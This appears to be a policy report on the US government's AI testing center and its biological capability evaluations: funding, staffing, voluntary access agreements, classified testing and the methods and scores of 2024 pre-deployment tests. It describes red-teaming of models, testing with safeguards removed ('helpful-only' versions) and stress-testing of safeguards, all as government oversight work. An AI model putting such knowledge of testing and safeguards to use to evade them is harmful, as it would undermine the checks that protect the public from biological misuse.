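The new term could eventually change what the center has to test. AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explained, and some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. For now, the center's work still covers today's chatbots, though the new term taken literally might exclude them, because the legal definition is the old definition of AI. But Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition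 for Congress. If Congress adopted one closer to the companies' meaning, the center's duty to test "SI capabilities" would shrink. Specialized biological tools would be the first to be excluded, since a model that designs proteins doesn't surpass people at much else.

### Attempts to put the center into law

The duties have no basis in law, so a commerce secretary could remove biosecurity from the list with just a press release and an edit to a web page. The government can also add duties quickly, as Trump did on June 2, 2026, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that centers on models' cyber capability. But developers and the center's staff cannot count on the biological work continuing if current officials lose interest in it.

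Members of both parties have tried to give the center a firmer legal basis. On February 26, 2026, senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which revived the title of the failed 2024 bill. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a discussion draft dated June 2, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose first title covers governing frontier AI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would write existing federal programs into law and override state AI laws for three years. The override makes the package harder to pass, because members who want a permanent center may not want to suspend their own states' laws to get it.

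A narrower bill by Obernolte got further. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25, and it would put the center into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is an early step, and by September Congress had stalled on AI. Some House Democrats were urging Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

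The list of duties is the part of any such law that matters most for biological testing. A law that established the center but let the commerce secretary choose its subjects would protect the office but not the biological tests. A law that named biosecurity without mentioning release dates would only make the 2025 wording permanent. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in January 2027.

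## Staff, money and leadership

By June 2025, when Brad Carson urged lawmakers to make sure the center had enough resources, NIST had lost about an eighth of its staff. The center is a tiny part of NIST, so its own share of losses could have been much larger or smaller. Press coverage in early 2025 often confused the center with NIST, and it mixed planned dismissals with actual ones.

### Planned and actual cuts at NIST

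On February 19, 2025, NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), or about one in seven of the roughly 3,400 staff reported by Fortune (2025). The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff running the CHIPS programs, which subsidize semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios wrote that the cuts left the AI Safety Institute "gutted", and Fortune described it as "effectively done for". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported only that the institute's staff "could also face cuts", and some of its sources said that officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss.

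The plan targeted probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a post or were recently promoted. The institute was 15 months old, so most of its staff probably fell into this group, and dismissing all of them would have nearly closed it.

On March 3 the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15 percent of the number in the February reports. Forty-two of them worked in the CHIPS offices, and "no technical staff were included", according to Axios (2025). Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) also reported both numbers. Later that month judges in California and Maryland ordered several agencies to offer dismissed probationary staff their jobs back, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025). Some of the 73 may have returned.

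NIST lost far more people through resignation and retirement than through dismissal. The administration's deferred-resignation program let federal employees quit and stay on the payroll for some months, and others took early retirement or a buyout. Szakal (2025) told NIST's advisory committee in *NIST Budget Update* that these programs and the probationary cuts had together reduced the staff by about 420 as of May 2025. If the 73 were the only dismissals, about five in six of those who left did so voluntarily, at least on paper. An agency that sheds staff this way has little control over who leaves, and people with AI skills had plenty of offers from companies.

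NIST continued to lose staff after May. Kevin Stine, director of its Information Technology Laboratory, said in CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) that by early 2026 NIST had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office. Stine's laboratory, which does much of NIST's other AI work, had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. AIP calculated that NIST as a whole had shrunk by 17 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the federal civilian workforce. The 700 positions would be more than 20 percent of Fortune's 3,400, so the two figures are probably based on different starting totals, or new hires filled some of the gaps.

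NIST was also short of permanent managers. Its acting director in June 2025 was Craig Burkhardt, a lawyer. His *NIST Announcements* (2025) includes a slide on leadership changes that lists seven officials, six of them in acting roles, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel. NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2025) name two more acting heads, for a total of nine including Burkhardt. A small unit relies on such offices for hiring, contracts and legal agreements. AIP found that the science agencies' heaviest losses were in administration and program management, so cuts to staff outside the center may have hurt it too.

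### What happened to the center's own staff

Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, left in early February 2025, before the reports of mass dismissals. That month the administration also left the institute's staff out of the delegation to an international AI summit in Paris. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story, mentions later departures without names or numbers. The public record does not show how many senior technical staff left in 2025.

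There is no public series of headcounts for the center either. The nearest substitute is the number of posts in NIST's whole AI program, which NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists as 81 in fiscal year 2025 and 93 in 2026. (Fiscal year 2025 began on October 1, 2024.) Every other laboratory program in the budget lost posts over the same period, from quantum science to fire research. The center has only some of the 93 posts, since the program also pays for AI researchers elsewhere at NIST, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that the administration emptied its AI offices.

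### Who does the biology

Job advertisements are the best public evidence about the center's biologists. In October 2024 the institute advertised for someone to lead its biosecurity team at $103,409 to $191,900 a year, according to NIST's *Biologist Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024). Applications closed two days after the presidential election, so anyone NIST hired through that advertisement would have been on probation when the dismissals began.

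The center sought biologists again after its first renaming. In December 2025 it invited biosecurity experts and computational and structural biologists to get in touch, through NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Early in 2026 NIST advertised for a scientist to test "frontier biological AI models", including protein design tools and models trained on biological sequences. The advertisement suggests that the center considered such models part of its job, which Adamson and Allen had been unsure about.

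In May 2026 the center sought a second specialist, this time to test chatbots. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* offered $121,785 to $197,200 a year. The new hire would report to a team lead, so the center had probably filled the job it advertised in 2024, or a similar one. Applicants already had to hold a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. A tester with that clearance can use classified knowledge of real threats, but requiring it excludes nearly everyone whose career has been in universities or AI companies.

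By September 30, 2026, the center had six teams, including one for chemistry and biology, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. That team's work included tests of models that predict and design molecules, and benchmarks to track how useful such models were becoming. None of the teams was hiring. The center may have filled both biology posts by then, but a general hold on hiring is more likely, since all six teams are unlikely to have been fully staffed at once.

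This record has a gap in 2025. It does not show who ran the center's biological and chemical tests in 2024, how many people did so, or whether they stayed through the cuts. The center had a biology team in late 2024 and in 2026, but it is unclear whether the members were the same.

The center can also ask for help inside NIST. The agency's Biosystems and Biomaterials Division works on screening DNA sequences and testing AI tools for biological design, its chief, Sheng Lin-Gibson, told the advisory committee in June 2025. But NIST's biotechnology program shrank from 163 posts to 150 between 2025 and 2026, and the administration asked Congress to cut its funding by 35 percent in 2027, to $38 million. The same request would have enlarged the center.

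### The budget

Congress first funded the institute in the spending bill for fiscal year 2024, giving it $10 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. In July 2024 the General Services Administration announced another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology (GSA, 2024). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes this second amount as a loan spread over 2025 and 2026. The second amount's stated purposes included testing models for "dual-use capabilities", a category that covers biology.

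Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work for fiscal year 2026, according to the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ. The center received up to $10 million of it. IFP added half of the loan and calculated a working budget of about $15 million a year.

| Fiscal year | The center | All of NIST's AI program | Posts in the AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | – | – |
| 2025 | No separate figure, plus part of the $10 million loan | $51 million | 81 |
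| 2026 | Up to $10 million (NIST counts a base of $11 million), plus the rest of the loan | $56 million | 93 |
| 2027, requested | $27 million | $73 million | 127 |

In its 2027 budget request, the administration wanted to cut NIST's total from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The only increase in the request was an extra $16 million for the center. NIST said that demands on the center were growing rapidly, including for work on "chemical/biological-related threats". About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and the other $5 million for research and published evaluations that would promote AI "that protects free speech and American values".

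Congress had not settled the center's funding when Gates and Szakal (2026) presented *NIST Budget Update* to the advisory committee in June. They put the request for the center at $28 million, $1 million more than the formal submission. The House markup they presented included slightly less for NIST's laboratories than the administration had requested, and they did not say how much of it would go to the center. Obernolte's bill would only authorize spending, and appropriators would still have to provide the money. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News still reported the center's budget as $10 million a year.

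That is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, by the same account, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. Counting the loan, the center had nearly a fifth of the UK figure, and the full 2027 request would bring it to about a third. The gap is much wider as a share of public spending. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share.

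OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money. Based on the tasks in the AI Action Plan, IFP estimated that a minimal center would cost $26 million a year and that one able to do everything the plan assigned to it would cost $84 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a larger center with its own high-security computers, at $67 million to $155 million a year plus setup costs. Both groups were arguing for a bigger center, so their estimates may be too high, but even IFP's minimal version would cost more than the center had.

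### What ten million dollars buys

Under IFP's cost assumptions, a budget of $10 million pays for about 22 people. IFP counted $350,000 a year for each technical specialist, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's running costs. It added 10 percent for other overhead, then 18 percent of the new total for contractors and computing. If one in seven people does management or support work, about 19 specialists remain, or roughly three for each of the six teams. A budget of $15 million pays for about 33 people, which leaves four or five specialists per team.

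NIST's own plans imply almost the same number. NIST asked for $16 million to add 34 posts, or about $472,000 per post including equipment and contracts. At that rate, $10 million would fund 21 posts. The 34 included two specialists in offensive hacking and no post with "biologist" in the title, although a biologist could fill one of the general research posts.

Three specialists can do a good deal with automated tests. Once they have written a set of biology questions and the grading software, they can run the test on each new model for little more than the cost of computing. IFP expected most such tests to last for years before they needed major updates, but that seems optimistic for biology, where o3 was already beating most expert virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2025. A test can't measure much further progress once models score near the top, so someone has to write a harder one.

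Suppose a study with human participants has 200 novices each spend 20 hours planning a harmless stand-in task, half with a model and half without. At $50 an hour, the participants would cost $200,000, and two specialists working on the study for half a year would cost another $350,000. The center could afford one such study, at a total of $550,000.

Having the novices do the work in a laboratory might take 160 hours each at the same pay, plus $7,000 a person for bench space, materials and supervision. That comes to $15,000 a person, or $3 million for 200 people. Three specialists for a year would bring the total to about $4 million, or 40 percent of the center's annual appropriation. These are round figures for illustration, and a real study could cost half or twice as much.

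A study large enough to detect the rare successes that worry governments most would be unaffordable. It would need about 430 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 3 percent success rate from a 0.5 percent one at the usual level of statistical significance. At $15,000 a person, the participants alone would cost nearly $13 million.

The center does not have to pay for everything itself. IFP thought other agencies with relevant expertise, such as the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, would probably help develop the tests on chemical and biological weapons. Agencies can also buy evaluations from the center or lend it staff. A tight budget therefore limits what the center can do alone more than it limits what the government can do. It also makes the center depend on partners with their own priorities for the most expensive evidence.

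### Three directors in four months

The center's leadership was unsettled for much of 2026. Early in the year, NIST scheduled Andrew Kane, the center's chief of staff, to represent the center at an advisory committee meeting. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but Burns was out of the post within days.

Accounts of why Burns left differ. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, said The Washington Post had reported that the administration asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

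The Commerce Department selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a story in the conservative Daily Signal. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

The two accounts disagree about whether Burns ever actually held the job. They don't conflict on the motive, because Commerce gave no reason for changing its mind and the Post's explanation would fit either sequence of events. It is reasonable to object to a developer's former employee overseeing tests of that developer's models, but the same objection would apply to former employees of any AI company, and a center that rejected all of them would lose many of the people who best understand frontier models.

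The department then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. It had not named one by early November.

Arvind Raman has been the center's acting director since Fall left. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become director of NIST only weeks earlier, on June 30, 2026. The center reports directly to the director of NIST. Raman now holds both posts, so he can give the center only part of his time. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

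### Whether the cuts crippled biological testing

Predictions in February 2025 that dismissals would gut the center were wrong about the center as a whole. It had published its first pre-deployment tests only at the end of 2024, and by 2026 it reported more than 40 evaluations of AI models. The dismissals mostly hit other parts of NIST, and a year later the administration that had planned them asked Congress to more than double the center's budget.

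The count is weaker evidence about biology because it covers all subjects. The center could have raised it by running more hacking tests without doing any more biology work. The count also gives a set of automated questions the same weight as a study that takes a year, so a short-staffed center could drop its slow work and still report a rising total. NIST's target has the same weakness. NIST promised Congress eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 if the center got the extra money and four if it did not, with no minimum for biology.

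The rise also does not show that the biologists from 2024 stayed, since automated tests are easy to repeat and partner agencies can supply expertise. The job advertisements are better evidence that the center kept or rebuilt some capacity in biology.

A lack of money probably limited biological testing more than the 2025 dismissals did. The center never had enough for large laboratory studies of uplift, even before the dismissals. The hiring freeze is a more immediate problem. If the biology team has about three specialists, as the budget suggests, one resignation would remove a third of it, and the center could not replace that person during the freeze.

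## Access to models and the classified route

The center's biology team of about three people depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which no federal law requires American developers to show the government. The center also has to ask for much of the relevant knowledge, because the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies hold most of the government's information on biological weapons, and much of it is classified.

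### How a model reaches the testers

Announcements by NIST and the developers describe most of the process, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer signs a voluntary agreement with the center. The first two agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.
2. The developer gives the center access to a new model, ideally before release. Access can begin while the developer is still working on the model. Anthropic gave the center and the UK institute its systems at various stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).
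3. The developer often supplies a version with weakened safeguards or none. Developers do this "frequently", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026.
4. The center's staff test the model, sometimes together with evaluators from other agencies. A biological test can involve three of the center's six teams. One manages the agreements, another works with developers on pre-deployment tests, and the chemistry and biology team writes the questions and interprets the answers.
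5. The center tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to change anything.

Biden's October 2024 memorandum directed the center to tell a developer if any agency found that its model could significantly harm public safety, and to pass on any recommendations (White House, 2024). The developer would then hear from one office instead of several that might disagree. The center also had to share the results of its first tests with the National Security Advisor and, where appropriate, with other agencies.

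If a developer keeps training a model after the center tests an early version, the released version may be better at biology than the one tested. Testing the final version gives a more accurate result but leaves the developer less time to respond. A good arrangement would give the center both versions, with enough days between the last test and the release to fix a problem.

### Why a refusal reveals so little

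Suppose the center tests a model with its safeguards on, using 100 hard questions about laboratory problems. The model refuses 85, answers 12 correctly and gets 3 wrong. Counting refusals as wrong answers gives a score of 12 percent. Leaving them out gives 80 percent, but only on the questions the safeguards let through, which are probably the most harmless. Neither figure measures the model's biological capability. Without safeguards, the same model might get 70 questions right, or only 20, since it may have refused many that it could not have answered anyway.

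A tester who saw only refusals would not know how much the model could help a user who worded a request to get past a filter, or a thief who copied the model.

Developers give testers a "helpful-only" model, which rarely refuses requests because the developers have removed certain safeguards. OpenAI has had outside experts try such a model and report on its capability. It treats this work as separate from red-teaming, which it uses to stress-test particular safeguards.

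Testing safeguards is also valuable, because most people who ask a public model for dangerous help will face those safeguards. The UK institute has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. For this work, OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and internal guidance on the company's policies. Testers with access to a model both with and without its safeguards can see what it would produce unfiltered and check how much of that the filter stops.

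Removing a model's safeguards may still not reveal everything it can do. For nuclear risks, Biden's memorandum directed the Energy Department to test models as they came and, where appropriate, after extra training or other changes that might improve their performance. He set no such rule for biology. NIST's "frequently" also leaves room for exceptions, and it is unclear whether the center's biological tests were among them.

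### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which the center announced on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, both companies would give the center access to major new models before and after release and work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The center planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with the UK institute.

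The center later renegotiated both agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST gave no date, but the plan came out in July 2025, so the new terms must date from between then and May 2026. The parties have not published either version. NIST's descriptions suggest that the emphasis shifted from safety across a range of risk areas in 2024 to national security and the state of international competition in AI in 2026. Biology fits both, so it probably lost less emphasis than subjects such as bias.

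On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). Officials wanted early access to identify threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse", Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Concern about hacking therefore seems to have drawn more attention to the center's access than concern about biology. The biologists still benefit if the agreements let them test the same models.

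The center has kept testing models before release, although Lutnick's list of its duties did not mention this. The 2026 agreements provide for such testing, and at the end of September 2026 NIST still described pre-deployment work with leading companies on the center's careers page.

| Term | What NIST has made public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The agreements are voluntary | How either side can end them |
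| Timing | Tests before and after release | How many days the center gets |
| Version | Often one with reduced or no safeguards | Whether a developer must supply one |
| Subject | National security capabilities and risks | Whether each agreement names biology |
| Secrecy | The agreements support testing in classified settings | Whether any biological test took place there |
| Response to a bad result | Information-sharing and voluntary improvements | Whether the developer must reply or delay release |

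The second unknown in the right-hand column matters more than the first. A center that gets a model two days before release can do little more than run automated question sets, whatever its agreement permits. The first matters less because the program is voluntary and a company can stop cooperating at any time.

Meta is the most obvious absence from the five companies that NIST has named, though it may have an unannounced agreement. On September 29, 2026, Meta signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord doesn't fill the gap,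 because auditing a company's controls is different from having a biologist test its model.

Nvidia, which helped build the large genome model Evo 2, is not on the public list, and neither are any of the nonprofit or university groups that make biological design tools. Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, is on the list, but NIST has not disclosed whether the agreement covers specialized tools or only general models.

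The center can test a company's released models without an agreement. It gets the same version as any customer, with the safeguards on, unless the company has published the parameters.

### More than forty evaluations

When NIST announced the three new agreements, it said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It gave no separate figure for biology.

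NIST also counted tests done both before and after release, but didn't say how many there were of each. The figure could include a few tests before release and three dozen after, or the reverse. NIST didn't define an evaluation either, so testing one model for hacking, chemistry and biology could count as one evaluation or three. It is also unclear whether tests of several versions of a model, submitted during training, would count separately.

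If the count began with the agreements of August 2024, the center averaged about two evaluations a month over 20 months. At that pace, a small biology team would have had to rely mostly on automated tests, unless other agencies did much of the work.

### Who holds the secret knowledge

Biden's memorandum had put the center in charge of unclassified tests. Other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields and, as far as secrecy rules allowed, send the center their results within 30 days.

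The arrangements were much firmer for hacking and nuclear weapons than for biology. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the nuclear arsenal for the Energy Department, had the same time to prepare nuclear tests. For biological and chemical weapons, Biden asked only for a roadmap within 210 days and a pilot project at the Energy Department to provide experts and facilities within 270 days. Those deadlines fell in May and July 2025, when the Trump administration was already reshaping the center. The public record does not show whether the agencies completed either task.

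It was also unclear which agency was in charge. Lawfare, a website on national security law, described Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats, in coordination with other agencies. But the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* assigns the Energy Department to coordinate assessments of those threats across the government. The memorandum doesn't fully support either reading, because it gives no agency sole charge of a classified biological test. Homeland Security was to supply threat information and help interpret results, the Energy Department was to provide the facilities, and both were to write the roadmap with the center after consulting the Pentagon.

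The roadmap had to include safeguards so that other countries would not mistake the evaluations for work on offensive weapons. A government laboratory that checks whether an AI model can help with a biological weapon may look to other countries as if it is developing one, which an international treaty forbids. Testing whether a model can find software flaws carries less of that risk.

NIST's published list of duties still has the center leading unclassified evaluations, but the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings. The center required a top-secret clearance of its new biologist, which suggests that it wanted a larger part in the classified work.

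When the government tests a model with secret questions, it does not want the company to see them, and the company does not want to hand over the model's parameters. In March 2026 the center began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). If the methods work, they could one day let officials put classified questions to a model without revealing them to its developer.

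### The TRAINS Taskforce

The center's main link to the security agencies is the TRAINS Taskforce, which it founded on November 20, 2024, and chairs. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the NIH, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They were to develop tests together, assess risks and run joint red-teaming exercises. The subjects included chemical and biological security, nuclear security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

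The taskforce continued after the center was first renamed, and it grew. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, and NIST said they regularly gave feedback on the center's evaluations. This is good evidence of organizational continuity but weaker evidence of biological work, because NIST has not said which agencies joined after 2024 or how many joint exercises dealt with biology.

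Membership of the taskforce does not guarantee expertise in biological weapons. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the original ten laboratories, sent an applied research psychologist who works on AI literacy and the head of its work on generative AI, according to PNNL (2024). Both have relevant skills, but neither job involves biological weapons. This example is weak evidence about the whole group, because other laboratories may have sent biologists and a taskforce on so many subjects also needs other specialists.

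### What the agencies have done with developers

The clearest public example of a classified test concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it for nuclear purposes, including weapons. The testing continued with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business for the testing.

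Anthropic explained that these risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because nuclear information is sensitive. In addition to testing, the company and the NNSA then worked with the Energy Department's laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. This let the company use government knowledge in its safeguards without learning every secret behind it.

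The same approach is harder to apply to biology because governments have kept nuclear weapons designs secret for decades, while much of the science relevant to biological weapons is public and also serves medicine. A filter strict enough to stop a weapon-maker may block a vaccine researcher who asks nearly the same question. Classified knowledge would still help testers judge which steps are the real obstacles, but it would not separate dangerous questions from legitimate ones as cleanly.

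The documented biological work with developers is less formal. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, an NNSA laboratory, to study the role of AI in wet labs, where people handle real biological materials. It was also investing in studies of whether novices could complete harmless stand-in tasks with a model's help. In 2026 OpenAI again named Los Alamos as a biosecurity partner, along with the center, the UK institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Los Alamos has laboratories and experienced staff that the center cannot afford. But OpenAI presented this work as research and did not describe it as a classified test or as part of a decision to release a particular model.

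Political disputes can interrupt such partnerships. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies early in 2026 to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, which put the NNSA's project with the company in doubt. Two months later, NIST still described its testing program as partly based on its renegotiated partnerships, so the center's agreement with Anthropic seems to have survived. The fate of the classified work is less clear. A break there would do more damage because few organizations could replace either partner.

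### How far goodwill goes

Voluntary access lets a developer withhold a model just when a test matters most. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's pre-release testing in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected US organizations could use the model at the time. A year earlier, Anthropic had given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development and to early versions of its safeguards. The case shows that a developer with a long record of cooperation can change the terms for a single model, though it involved the British institute and does not show that the American center lost access.

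Biden's memorandum had the same weakness, since it made the first tests "subject to private sector cooperation", and Trump has not removed it. His order of June 2, 2026, provides for a 30-day review window, but only for models that pass a threshold of hacking ability. The tests the White House finalized that August were also voluntary, and an official gave no immediate details on how the government would report the results, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

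Defenders of the arrangement can reply that developers want these tests. Anthropic has praised the national security expertise that governments bring to the work, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. The UK's AI Security Institute says its joint work with developers is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help companies make their systems more secure. Companies get skilled testers at little cost, and the testers' findings have led Anthropic to change its defenses. Mandatory testing might also make cooperation worse, because companies could do only what the law requires. A willing company may offer prototypes and internal documents that officials wouldn't have known to request.

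This reply is strongest for tests of safeguards, because every developer gains when a friendly tester finds a weakness before an attacker does. A test of biological capability may instead show that the model itself gives dangerous help. The developer can address this only with stronger safeguards, a delay or a restricted release, all of which cost money. A company might still prefer to know, especially if it fears being blamed for an attack, but its interests no longer fully match the government's.

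The reply also rests on the companies that have chosen to take part. The developers least interested in testing would be the ones without an agreement, and the center's announcements seldom include their views on its usefulness. Outsiders also cannot tell which signatories have cooperated fully, because NIST does not publish which models each developer submitted or when. A company could hold back one biologically capable model, keep submitting the rest, and remain on the center's list of partners.

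## How biological capability is measured

The center first described a biological test in detail in late 2024, when it and the UK institute published two joint pre-deployment tests, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the scores are outdated. The methods are still worth examining because the testers were open about what they could not establish, and the center has since worked on some of the same gaps.

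### The two tests of 2024

Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of access and shared its first findings with the developer before release. NIST published the Sonnet results on November 19, four weeks after the model's release, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. It published the o1 results on December 18, 13 days after that model's release, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The UK institute withheld its biology findings both times, so only the US institute's are public.

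US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, wrote in their technical report on Sonnet that models already performed at or near expert level on many textbook biology exams. The testers would have learned little from higher scores on those exams, so the center used LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks that comes with scores from PhD-level biologists. The testers ran five of its eight question sets, 1,166 questions in all, on both models.

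| Question set | Questions | What it tests | Largest standard error | Upgraded Sonnet against human experts | o1 against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | 2 points | Slightly better, with tools | Weaker but close, with tools |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning multi-step work with pieces of DNA | 9 points | Significantly weaker | Weaker on single answers, about equal on a vote of 20 |
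| ProtocolQA | 108 | Understanding and troubleshooting lab protocols | 5 points | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting figures in research papers | 4 points | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting tables in research papers | 3 points | Similar | Similar |

The comparisons are in words because the center published its biology results only as bar charts, though it gave percentages for its hacking tests. The error bars show one standard error, which measures how much a score might change with a different sample of questions. For a score *p* on *N* questions, the standard error is about √(*p*(1−*p*)/*N*). The table gives its largest value, which occurs when the model gets half the questions right. A range of one standard error on either side of the score captures the true value only about two times in three. A 95 percent interval is nearly twice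 as wide, so a score of 50 percent on the 33 cloning questions is consistent with a true ability anywhere from 33 to 67 percent.

The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June 2024 predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. On biology, each new model did about as well as the best of the models it was compared with, except that the upgraded Sonnet did better on sequences. But the testers had tuned their set-up for the two Sonnet models, which may have lowered the OpenAI models' scores.

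### How small choices moved the scores

The human experts had used software for the sequence and cloning questions, so the center gave the models a Python environment with standard packages for handling DNA sequences. Staff read the logs of trial runs, found the errors the models kept making, and adjusted the set-up. The upgraded Sonnet beat the experts on sequence questions when it had these tools, but without them it scored significantly below the experts on every type of question except those about tables. The tools made no clear difference to its cloning score.

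The same model was better than a PhD biologist at sequence work when the testers let it run code, and worse when they didn't. The center argued that the higher score was more realistic because anyone misusing a model could also let it run code.

On cloning questions, o1 did worse than the experts when it answered once, but matched them when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had it answer each question 20 times and counted the most frequent answer. If a model picked the right one of four options half the time and spread its errors evenly over the other three, for example, the most frequent of 20 answers would be right about 94 percent of the time. Voting does not help if the model keeps making the same mistake. The center did not use repeated answers on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost, though a person with one question could easily afford 20 attempts.

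The multiple-choice format raised scores. When the center rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply their own answers, o1 and the other models did worse on most types of question. Some of o1's errors were tiny. The testers marked one answer wrong because it gave the length of a DNA fragment as 380 units and the answer key had 379. A strict key suits automatic grading, but that difference might have gone unnoticed in a laboratory.

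The human score also depended on how the center counted skipped questions. The biologists could skip questions and the models could not, so the center gave the biologists the credit that random guessing would earn on average. A biologist who skipped 20 of 100 four-option questions and got 68 of the rest right would score 73, including 5 points for the skipped questions. When the center let the models skip questions too, they attempted fewer than the biologists did and got a larger share of their answers wrong.

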